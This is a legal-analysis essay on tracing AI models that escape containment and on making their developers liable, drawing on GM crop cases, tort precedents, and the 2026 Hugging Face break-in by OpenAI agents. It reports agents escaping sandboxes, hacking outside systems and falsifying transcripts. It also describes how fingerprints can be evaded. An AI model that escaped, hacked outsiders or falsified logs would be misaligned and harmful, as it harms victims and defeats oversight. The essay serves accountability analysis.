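Two American cases show how tracing works for modified crops. Aventis CropScience engineered StarLink maize to produce Cry9C, a protein toxic to certain insects. Cry9C resembled known human allergens in some ways, so the Environmental Protection Agency allowed StarLink for uses such as animal feed and ethanol but not for human food. In September 2000, the Washington Post reported traces of StarLink in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of food products.

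The source was easy to identify because no other maize on the market was designed to make Cry9C. Testing also spread quickly. By mid-October, two large grain companies, Archer-Daniels-Midland and Cargill, were using new test kits at their mills, and Archer-Daniels-Midland had already rejected several loads, according to IATP's *The StarLink Situation*.

Establishing how StarLink had reached a given load was much harder. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In Re StarLink Corn Products Liability Litigation* (2002), noted that maize pollen drifts between farms and that grain from hundreds of thousands of farms mixes in shared stores and lorries. The farmers suing Aventis alleged that it had left required labels off some packages, had failed to make growers sign the required contracts, and had told its seed representatives that they need not advise growers to keep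 StarLink separate. The court had to assume these allegations were true because it was deciding only whether the case could continue. It let farmers sue if either route had contaminated their own maize, so they did not have to prove which one.

Some consumers claimed that StarLink had made them ill. The Centers for Disease Control tested 17 of them and found no antibodies consistent with an allergic reaction to it. Scientists could show that the protein was in the food, but not that it had harmed these people. The companies still settled a consumer lawsuit for $9 million, and Aventis and its seed distributor later settled with farmers for about $110 million.

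The other case involved LibertyLink 601, a rice engineered to survive a weedkiller. Bayer, which had taken over Aventis' crop business, had never sold it. In August 2006 the Department of Agriculture announced that traces of it were in the American long-grain rice supply. Laboratories can identify such a plant by copying a chosen stretch of its DNA until it can be detected. The most specific tests detect the point where the inserted DNA joins the plant's own. Several LibertyLink varieties carried the same added gene, but each had it at a different place in its DNA.

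The department investigated for more than a year without establishing how the rice had got into the commercial supply. Bayer was still held liable, because all LibertyLink 601 originated in field trials run by Bayer or the business it had bought. A court may not need to know how something escaped if all of it came from a single source.

### From contamination to lost money

Most rice farmers lost money mainly because the price of rice fell, which affected them whether or not their own crop was contaminated. Futures prices dropped immediately and European shops took American rice off their shelves, according to an account that year by farmdoc, an agricultural project at the University of Illinois. But rice prices change for many reasons. Economists working for Bayer disputed whether movements in futures showed what producers had actually received, according to *Genetically Modified Rice Litigation*,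 a case summary by Analysis Group, the consultancy that supported those economists.

In 2008 Judge Catherine Perry refused to let hundreds of farmers sue as a single class because their claims differed too much, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Farmers denied class-action suit*. Test trials followed, and Bayer had won none of them when it offered to settle in 2011, according to farmdoc daily's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination*. Under the settlement, farmers could prove their market losses with a government form showing how many acres of rice they had planted. Most would receive about $310 an acre, according to Gray Reed, a law firm involved in the case. Bayer could withdraw unless the farmers taking part accounted for at least 85 per cent of the country's rice acreage between 2006 and 2009.

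The settlement paid growers by formula instead of requiring each one to prove what caused their loss. This worked because every grower sold into the same market and the government already had records of what they had planted. If an AI model broke into a thousand companies, a similar formula might pay a fixed sum for each server they had to rebuild. It would work less well for stolen data, because a person whose details have leaked in several breaches usually can't show which one led to a fraud.

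Rice mills, dryers and transport companies also sued, and in October 2011 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled in *In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation* that their negligence claims could go to trial. Bayer employees had testified that they knew that the rice might escape, that the European Union would not accept it and that an escape would damage the European market. The court added that the duty to contain the rice existed partly to protect markets, so lost sales were the kind of harm the duty was meant to prevent. A developer that has published warnings about its model's hacking ability would similarly struggle to argue that a break-in by the model was unforeseeable.

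### Ways to identify a model

A modified plant passes its inserted DNA to its seeds, and the victim usually has some grain left to test for it. Someone harmed by an AI model may have nothing comparable. In the attack on Hugging Face, the weights never left OpenAI's machines. In other cases, a copy running on a hijacked computer could disappear before anyone looked for it. The best way to trace the harm therefore depends on whether investigators can get the weights, question the running model, read text it wrote, or see the developer's records.

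If investigators seize a machine holding a copy of the weights, they can compare it with the developer's original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units, and the test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. The matched units are in nearly the same order if one model descends from the other, but in random order if the two models started training from different random numbers. Researchers can therefore calculate how likely so similar an order would be by chance.

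Using a test that compares models' weights, researchers examined 21 models of the same design and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (fragments of words), more than a third as many as the original model was trained on. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2. Someone can defeat this test by deliberately rearranging a model's weights, so the researchers built a second test that tolerates such changes but does not give exact probabilities.

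Researchers disagree somewhat about how much retraining these methods can withstand. *SELF* (2025) reports that its fingerprint stayed close to the original's even after retraining that badly damaged the model's performance. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that long retraining and heavy pruning (removing parts of a model) can change the weights too much for these methods. Each paper promotes its own method, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive.

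False matches are probably a bigger worry in court, since they could make the wrong company pay. Tang and colleagues studied methods that compare the activity inside two models as they process the same text. Among seven models, none derived from another, they found similarity scores from 0.61 to 0.80 even after correcting for a known bias. An earlier method had treated models as unrelated only if they scored below 0.5. One model was more similar to an unrelated model than to a retrained version of itself.

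A correct match can also mislead. The weight test in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which came first. If two companies each retrained the same open-weight model and one version escaped, the escaped copy could match both companies' versions. This problem does not arise with LibertyLink 601, which had only one original source.

If a suspected copy is running on someone else's server, investigators may be able to question it but not inspect its weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives an unusual wrong answer. A model that gives the same wrong answers is probably related to the original. In 770 comparisons, the method identified 87.8 per cent of related pairs and wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated ones.

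An error rate of 1 per cent would be a problem in a wide search. Suppose investigators test 1,000 models, one of which is an escaped copy. They would probably find it, but they should also expect about ten false matches, so any single match would have only about an 8 per cent chance of being right. The method is much more useful for checking a model that other evidence already points to.

These figures also assume that whoever runs the model is not trying to evade the test. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a determined host could defeat ten such schemes, most of them completely. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) shows that a fingerprint based on a model's answers can pass to a new model trained on those answers, which would then match even though nobody had copied any weights. Thakur and Khoury's test distinguished such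 models from true descendants, but it requires access to the weights, and they ran these comparisons on very small models.

A watermark is a pattern that a developer plants in a model or its output to make it recognisable later. It is the closest equivalent to an inserted gene, but easier to lose. Retraining often destroys watermarks, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. *EverTracer* (2025) found that one kind of planted fingerprint almost vanished after ordinary retraining, while others lasted better. If the developer's servers add the watermark to the model's text, a stolen copy running elsewhere won't add it.

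Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to trace a model from its text alone, without a watermark. A model retains recent training material slightly better than older material, so its text carries a faint trace of the order of its training data. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens of text, far more than a ransom note or a few phishing emails would provide. Another can work with a few hundred tokens but requires retraining several copies of the developer's model. Both versions depend on training records that only the developer is likely to have, and the developer would be the defendant in a lawsuit.

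When a model breaks out, the best evidence is usually the developer's own record of what its agents did. Hugging Face found the intruder but did not know whose it was, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's records were needed to connect its models to the intrusion.

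Logs can show which agent acted, when and on whose instructions, whereas a fingerprint cannot distinguish between identical copies of a model. But the developer's logs cover only what happens on its own systems, and agents may tamper with them. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found deliberately falsified outputs in more than 7 per cent of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, though they did not see any agent successfully alter the authoritative record. A court should therefore ask whether the agents could write to the log, and check it against the victim's records. A developer could make its logs more credible by storing them where its agents cannot access them.

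| Evidence | What investigators need | Does it survive retraining? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic marker in a crop | A sample of the crop | Does not apply, but offspring can inherit it | Does not show the route |
| Fingerprint of weights | The suspect's weights and the original's | Usually, though long retraining may weaken it | May show only a shared ancestor |
| Answers to test questions | Access to the running model | Often | False matches, and hosts can evade it |
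| Watermark | A mark planted beforehand | Often not | A stolen copy may not have one |
| Developer's logs | The developer's cooperation or a court order | Does not apply | They miss copies running elsewhere, and agents may falsify them |

### When another person's choice intervenes

An intervening cause is an event that comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Bayer argued that other people's acts or omissions had broken the causal link between its field trials and the mills' losses. The Missouri court rejected this defence without leaving it to a jury. It held that any carelessness by others was foreseeable, and that contamination of ordinary rice was exactly the risk Bayer had a duty to prevent.

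The same reasoning would apply if an escaped model broke into a computer whose owner had not installed a security update. Unpatched computers are common, and any developer knows that a model good at hacking will look for them. The owner's carelessness would therefore not normally release the developer from liability.

The owner's carelessness might still reduce what the owner could recover. The court let a jury decide whether some of the rice companies had contributed to their own losses, because there was evidence that they had not tested their rice before the 2006 announcement and had certified it to European buyers as free of modified rice. A developer could similarly argue that a victim contributed to its own losses by leaving its passwords exposed in public, as some Hugging Face users had.

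Harm is harder to trace to the developer when someone else commits a deliberate crime, because courts are more willing to treat a criminal's decision as a new cause, unless the defendant had a duty to guard against that very crime. Stolen weights seem to fit this exception, because the main reason to guard weights is that somebody might take and misuse them. If poor security let a thief copy a model that was good at hacking, and the thief used it to hack a bank, the developer would have a weak argument that the theft broke the chain of causation. The argument would be stronger if the thief had spent months retraining the model to do something it could not do before.

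Liability also depends on how precisely the developer must have foreseen the harm. Yao discusses Anat Lior's argument that AI misbehaviour is foreseeable in general, even if nobody could have predicted the particular act. The rice ruling supports this view, because Bayer did not need to know which route its rice would take. Yao accepts that the argument helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide blame among several people who could all foresee the general danger.

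A developer is less likely to avoid liability by arguing that the model made its own choices. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, already prevents defendants from relying solely on the fact that an AI system acted autonomously.

### Two hundred copies

A fingerprint can show that an escaped model came from a particular developer without showing which copy caused the harm. That matters when different people are responsible for different copies. Sometimes nobody will be able to connect each act to a human principal, which is what Arbel and colleagues want the law to do.

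Suppose an escaped model is running as 200 copies. Criminals have retrained 50 of them, and the other 150 are unchanged. The copies cause many separate harms totaling $10 million, and each copy is equally likely to have caused any one of them. No evidence survives to tell the copies apart. Suppose also that the law holds the developer responsible for the unchanged copies but not for the retrained ones.

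In most civil cases in the United States and England, a claimant has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. For each harm, there is a 75 per cent chance that an unchanged copy caused it. If the court accepts this as proof, every victim wins and the developer pays the full $10 million, although its share of the harm is probably about $7.5 million.

If only 80 copies are unchanged and criminals have retrained the other 120, the chance that an unchanged copy harmed any given victim falls to 40 per cent. Every victim then loses, and the developer pays nothing for the roughly $4 million of harm the unchanged copies caused. The developer would pay $10 million if 101 copies were unchanged but nothing if 100 were, so it would benefit if criminals retrained more copies.

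Courts might not accept the 75 per cent figure. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a Massachusetts case from 1945, a bus forced a woman's car off course. She argued that the bus probably belonged to the defendant, the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street. The court held that the odds alone were not enough to prove whose bus it was. If a court took the same view of the 200 copies, the developer would pay nothing in either case.

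Proportional liability avoids the sudden jump. Each defendant pays a share of the damages equal to the probability that it caused the harm, so the developer pays $7.5 million if 150 copies are unchanged and $4 million if 80 are. Over many similar harms, the developer's total payments should be close to the harm its copies caused. Proportional liability also gives the developer a steady reason to find and remove copies. If each copy does $50,000 of harm on average, removing an unchanged copy before it does any harm would save the developer about $50,000.

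This arrangement is less fair to individual victims. With 150 unchanged copies, the developer pays every victim 75 per cent of their loss, including those attacked by a retrained copy. Victims have to seek the rest from criminals they will probably never find. Britain had the same argument over asbestos in 2006, when the House of Lords held in *Barker v Corus* that employers who had negligently exposed a worker to asbestos should each pay only a share of the damages for the resulting cancer. Parliament reversed the rule for that disease within months, largely because workers would otherwise have lost the shares owed by employers that no longer existed.

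Proportional liability also depends on estimating how much harm each copy does. Criminals probably retrain a model because they want it to attack people. If each retrained copy does three times as much harm as an unchanged one, the 150 unchanged copies account for half the total harm, and the developer's share drops from $7.5 million to $5 million. Lawyers would argue over these estimates, and the developer would usually have the better data.

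### Other ways to deal with the uncertainty

Under a *presumption of causation*, the court would assume that an unchanged copy did the harm unless the developer proved otherwise. With no evidence to tell the copies apart, the developer could not prove otherwise and would pay $10 million whether 150 or 80 copies were unchanged. The German presumption about engineered properties is narrower, and the EU's new product liability rules also contain presumptions.

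The best argument for a presumption is that the developer can do the most to make its model traceable. It can keep reliable logs, preserve reference copies of its weights and plant watermarks, while victims can do none of this. But a developer that did all of it could still have to pay for harm caused by criminals. With 80 unchanged copies, it would pay about $6 million for harm that was probably not its responsibility. A fairer presumption would apply only if the developer had failed to keep the records or reference copies needed to investigate.

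Under *joint liability*, the developer and the criminals would each be liable for the full $10 million. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could show that he had not caused the injury.

But both hunters had been careless and both were in court. The criminals who retrained the 50 copies would probably not be identified or brought to court, so in practice the developer would bear the whole loss. That seems right if the developer's carelessness let the criminals get the model, but harsh if the developer had taken good precautions.

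| Rule | Developer pays with 150 unchanged copies | Developer pays with 80 unchanged copies |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $10 million | Nothing |
| Proportional liability | $7.5 million | $4 million |
| Presumption the developer cannot rebut | $10 million | $10 million |
| Joint liability, with the criminals missing | $10 million | $10 million |

*Market-share liability* applies when the victim cannot tell which company's product did the harm. California's Supreme Court used it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug that doctors had given to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and few daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. The court let the daughters recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

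Dividing liability by share of sales fits AI models poorly because they are not interchangeable. Some are much better at hacking than others, and some developers guard their weights more carefully. Sales are also a poor guide to escapes. Suppose one developer has 90 per cent of sales but only 50 of 200 escaped copies, and a smaller rival has the other 150. If the copies do $10 million of harm, the larger developer would owe $9 million based on sales but $2.5 million based on escaped copies. The count of escaped copies is the better measure, but it may be impossible to obtain.

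For a large number of similar harms, proportional liability combined with a presumption against developers that have kept inadequate records is probably the least distorting of these rules. But the developer's share needs to be calculated only if it is not responsible for the retrained copies. If its careless security allowed the escape, and the criminals' use of the model was a risk that better security should have prevented, it could be liable for the harm done by all 200 copies. As with Bayer's rice, nobody would then need to prove which copy caused which harm.

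## Is a developer liable under the law as it stands?

To recover a loss from the developer of an escaped model, a victim must show that the model caused the loss and that a legal rule makes the developer responsible for that kind of loss. Negligence is the best candidate in most countries. A negligence claim should work reasonably well for a company whose own systems an AI agent damaged, but much less well for people who lost money because somebody else's systems went down. As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have decided a claim over an escaped model, so the answer depends on older cases, several of them about viruses and crops.

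### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it, and caused harm that was foreseeable and of a kind the law compensates.

Employers are normally liable for what their employees do at work, even if they were careful themselves. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), points out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. For now, the law treats AI agents very differently, so the victim has to show that someone who built, tested or supervised the model was at fault.

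OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face attack can be criticised on several grounds. It switched off the models' safeguards, its staff saw in late May that agents were reaching the internet, and it restarted the tests on 7 July after agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI could reply that a test of hacking ability is worthless with the safeguards on, and that it relied on the sandbox instead. That is a fair answer for the first test but a much weaker one for the restart, because by then OpenAI knew that the agents could get around its controls.

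Anthropic's mistake was simpler, since nobody made sure the test environment was offline. But the environment belonged to its contractor, Irregular, so a victim might sue both companies. Experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect such cases to have several defendants, who may then bring claims against one another. They also expect developers to argue that the breach was unintentional and that they took reasonable precautions.

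The law has not settled what counts as reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, so claimants would have to show that a developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The federal guidance of October 2026 on incident response is voluntary, but a claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful developer does. It would be weaker evidence in cases about earlier conduct.

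A victim may not need to know exactly what went wrong inside the company. Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle ran a red light, for example, a court could infer fault without looking at the data. An agent that escapes a supposedly sealed test and gets into a stranger's database might justify the same inference. The comparison is imperfect because cars clearly must stop at red lights, whereas a careful team can miss a previously unknown software flaw like the one OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet.

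### When the only loss is money

English courts have twice dealt with claims that a virus escaped from a laboratory at Pirbright in Surrey. In the first case, *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), cattle near the laboratory had caught foot-and-mouth disease. The government closed two local cattle markets, and the auctioneers who worked there lost business. To decide the point of law, the judge assumed that the institute had carelessly let the virus out. He accepted that it owed a duty to cattle owners, because the virus could obviously infect their animals. But he held that it owed no duty to the auctioneers, even though their loss was foreseeable, because they owned nothing that the virus could damage.

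Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. Courts are reluctant to compensate it because one accident can affect an almost unlimited number of people. If the auctioneers could sue, so could the hauliers, the butchers and the pub next to the market. But a careless laboratory then pays for only part of the harm it does, so it has less reason to be careful.

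The virus escaped from Pirbright again in 2007. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains on a site that a public research institute shared with Merial, a private vaccine maker. The government restricted the movement of livestock, and a group of farmers whose animals never caught the disease sued for their losses. They argued that the restrictions had also physically harmed some of the animals. In *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health* (2009), the High Court rejected their claims without a full trial. The government did compensate the farmers whose herds it slaughtered, but with public funds.

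The claimant in *Marsh v Baxter* (2014), Steve Marsh, was an organic farmer in Western Australia. In late 2010 his neighbour, Michael Baxter, cut a crop of genetically modified canola and left it in rows to dry, and the wind blew some of it onto Marsh's farm. Marsh's certifier withdrew organic status from about 70 per cent of his land, which cost him roughly A$85,000.

Marsh lost. The canola was harmless to his sheep and land and couldn't breed with anything he grew, so the judge treated his loss as purely financial. The loss arose from his contract with the certifier, and the judge thought the certifier had misapplied its own standards. Baxter had also used an ordinary method of harvesting. An appeal failed by two votes to one in 2015. Marsh would have had a better chance in Germany, where the Genetic Engineering Act gives neighbouring farmers a claim for this kind of loss.

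Suppose an escaped model takes down a hosting platform for a week. The platform is like the cattle owners in *Weller*, because the model attacked the platform's own machines. A thousand online shops that could not trade that week are like the auctioneers, and would probably recover nothing in negligence unless they had a contract or some other special relationship with the developer.

Even the platform might struggle to show that its property was damaged. A cow that catches a disease is physically damaged, but a server that has run an intruder's code often works well once wiped. A court might treat the clean-up as the repair of damaged property, or as money spent on property that was never damaged. Copying data is even harder to fit into the rule, because the owner still has the data. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California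 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but the owners still have those datasets.

California law matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court considered a gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of families from their homes. It held that local shops that had lost customers could not recover purely economic losses from the gas company in negligence. American courts disagree on this, and the Missouri court in the Bayer rice litigation thought that the duty to contain the rice existed partly to protect markets.

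### What a developer could foresee

Courts judge carelessness by what people knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an anaesthetic paralysed two patients after it was contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The hospital was not liable because nobody knew of that danger when the operations took place in 1947. Lord Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles".

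On this approach, the public disclosures of July 2026 changed the legal position of the whole industry. Calo told AFP, in a story carried by eNCA, that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not. He said that proving somebody could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Foreseeability also depends on what a company knows privately. Claude's January break-in happened before the public had heard of any such case, and Anthropic learned of it only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. OpenAI is in a weaker position because of what its staff saw in May and June. California's Attorney General argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state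 adds that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI has also admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but a developer with that many earlier incidents will struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

The disclosures are better evidence about breakouts than about self-exfiltration, which has still not been publicly confirmed in any case. To show that self-exfiltration was foreseeable, a claimant would have to rely on staged experiments in which models tried to take their own weights, and on developers' plans for preventing it. That is probably enough, since Bayer did not have to foresee exactly how its rice would spread.

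Foreseeability helps only the victims whose kind of loss the law already compensates. It may also matter less as precautions improve, because a developer that foresees an escape and takes every reasonable step against it has not been negligent if the model gets out anyway. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. The main alternative is strict liability, which some countries apply to dangerous activities. Applying it to escaped models would require courts to extend existing rules or legislators to write new ones.

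### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability is already a form of strict liability. The victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that enter the market or come into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

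The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers. It does not cover free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's cybersecurity and any ability it has to keep learning after its release.

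Three rules make it easier to prove a case about a complicated product. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product is defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

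A further presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case because of technical complexity. They need only show that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules would be much fairer to an injured person suing a frontier developer than ordinary negligence law, which requires the claimant to identify the developer's carelessness first.

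The directive also narrows a defence for manufacturers that keep control of a product after selling it. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first reached the market. That defence no longer applies if the defect results from a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within the manufacturer's control. A developer that serves a model from its own computers has this control, so if an update leads the model to break into other people's systems, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the version it launched behaved well.

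But the directive covers very little of the harm from the 2026 incidents. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A person would have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a freelance designer would not have one for losing a client's files. If an agent copied a person's private messages but left them intact, that person would have a claim only if the copying led to one of the other kinds of damage.

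### An escaped model that was never on sale

A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Placing on the market" means supplying a product in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not anybody pays. "Putting into service" means using a product in the EU for the first time as part of a business, when nobody has supplied it before.

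An internal research model, like the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, should fall under the exemption if the developer trains and tests it only in the United States, because the developer has then never supplied or used it in the EU. The exemption should still apply if the model breaks into a computer in Paris and deletes somebody's photographs, because it got there without the developer supplying it to anyone.

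A model that the developer uses inside the EU is harder to classify. In *Veedfald* (2001), a case under the old directive, one Danish hospital made a defective fluid for flushing a donor kidney, and the kidney was ruined when another hospital used it. The hospitals' owner argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, but the EU's Court of Justice disagreed because the owner had used the fluid to treat a patient. By the same logic, a developer that uses an unreleased model to answer its European customers' questions has probably put it into service. Running the same model in a sealed test is much closer to testing a prototype in a workshop.

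In *Veedfald*, the court also explained that the old exemption was mainly for cases in which someone other than the producer caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. It also mentioned uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture was complete. Theft of an unreleased model fits the first description, and a model exfiltrating itself fits the second. If courts read the new exemption the same way, the developer would avoid product liability in both cases.

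A developer could not use the exemption for a commercial model that broke out while working for a customer. GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case, because OpenAI sold a version of it but tested it with the safeguards off. OpenAI could argue that the version under test was a different product, and a claimant could reply that the weights, which produce the model's output, were the same or nearly so.

The exemption makes less sense for AI than for ordinary goods. A faulty toaster that never leaves the factory rarely hurts a consumer, but developers often test unreleased models with fewer safeguards than the ones they sell. The victim of an escaped research model would have to sue in negligence instead. The Supplementary Protocol avoids this gap by expressly covering organisms meant to stay contained.

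American product liability has a similar limit. It generally applies to those who sell or distribute products, and courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a death to proceed, based on the design of Character.AI, a publicly released chatbot app. A business suing for the cost of removing an unreleased model from its servers would be asking a court to extend product liability much further.

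### Hacking law and intent

The attack on Hugging Face looks like an ordinary computer crime, and victims of such crimes can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on hacking. The act covers almost any computer connected to the internet. To sue, a victim must show certain kinds of harm, most commonly a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, so victims can recover much of what negligence law may treat as purely economic loss.

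The act requires intent, which makes a developer's liability hard to establish. It applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, or who knowingly sends code and intends it to do damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get in, but the act applies to people and companies, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the break-in. No court has decided whether an agent's intent counts as its developer's.

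Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to make a developer liable under the act. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) cite the provision on recklessly causing damage. They argue that a company could be liable if it disables the safeguards on a highly capable model and runs it in an environment with some connection to the outside world. That describes OpenAI's test quite well. But the provision also requires that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in.

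Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), the leading case on a program that spread by itself. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm to show how weak computer security was. He meant it to spread widely without attracting attention, so it was designed to skip computers that reported already having a copy. Morris feared that administrators would defeat the worm by faking that report, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres filled up with copies and crashed. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000.

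Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. The appeal court upheld his conviction because the act then required the government to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Congress has since rewritten that part of the act, which now grades offences by whether the damage was intentional, reckless or neither.

Under this decision, a person who tells an agent to break into one computer and copy itself onward, as Palisade Research did on machines it had rented, could not escape liability just because the copies spread further than expected. The decision is much less helpful to the victim of a breakout that the developer did not intend, because Morris designed his worm to enter other people's computers. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, has the same limitation. The court allowed a customer to continue with his claim that a remote software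 update had damaged his car, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

Former prosecutors are also divided. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the attacks. He also thinks an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to them. Calo, too, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur. His test is stricter than the one in many American criminal statutes, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring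 a serious risk.

Raj has the better reading of the July attack, at least on the federal statute. His argument gets weaker each time a developer repeats a test that has already led to break-ins, because a company that knows its agents will probably attack outsiders and runs them anyway is much closer to intending the result.

A victim cannot avoid the problem by alleging careless design under the act, because its civil provision expressly rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software.

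### What AB 316 removes

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without the law, a developer might have argued that the AI's decision was an independent event that broke the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm.

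The law does not affect most other defences. A developer can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly to blame. In a lawsuit over the Claude incidents, for example, Anthropic could not defend itself by saying that Claude chose to attack, but it could argue that it had taken reasonable care, that Irregular had misconfigured the test, or that the victim had left its systems badly protected.

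AB 316 also does not create a new right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove every part of an existing claim, which in a hacking case includes what the defendant knew or intended. "We did not know that our agents were doing this" is a different argument from "the agents did it on their own", although the same facts may support both. If courts treat the two arguments as equivalent, AB 316 could make developers liable for almost any break-in by their agents. The wording suggests a narrower effect, because a developer who denies knowledge is only challenging the claimant's proof.

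### The lawsuits so far

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, in the first known lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly gaining access to Hugging Face's systems, or causing its agents to do so, without permission. LASST argues that staff or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). For wilful blindness, American courts usually require more than carelessness: the person must have believed that something was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests helps LASST's case, but OpenAI also investigated the takeover and closed the routes it found, so it is hard to argue that it deliberately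 avoided finding out.

LASST's second problem is that the agents attacked somebody else. The owner of a computer can sue for damages under the state's computer crime law, but LASST owns none of the computers involved. It has therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the loss LASST relies on is dozens of hours of staff time, which it diverted to briefing regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on the basis of staff time, provided the association had not spent that time on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI calls LASST's claim "completely without merit".

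Two broader cases followed in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined, names five developers and lists incidents including the false police tip in Philadelphia and the breach of an Australian health database. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI on 16 November.

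| Claimant | Defendants | Legal basis | What the claimant wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based partly on the state's computer crime law | Injunction and legal costs |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Injunction |
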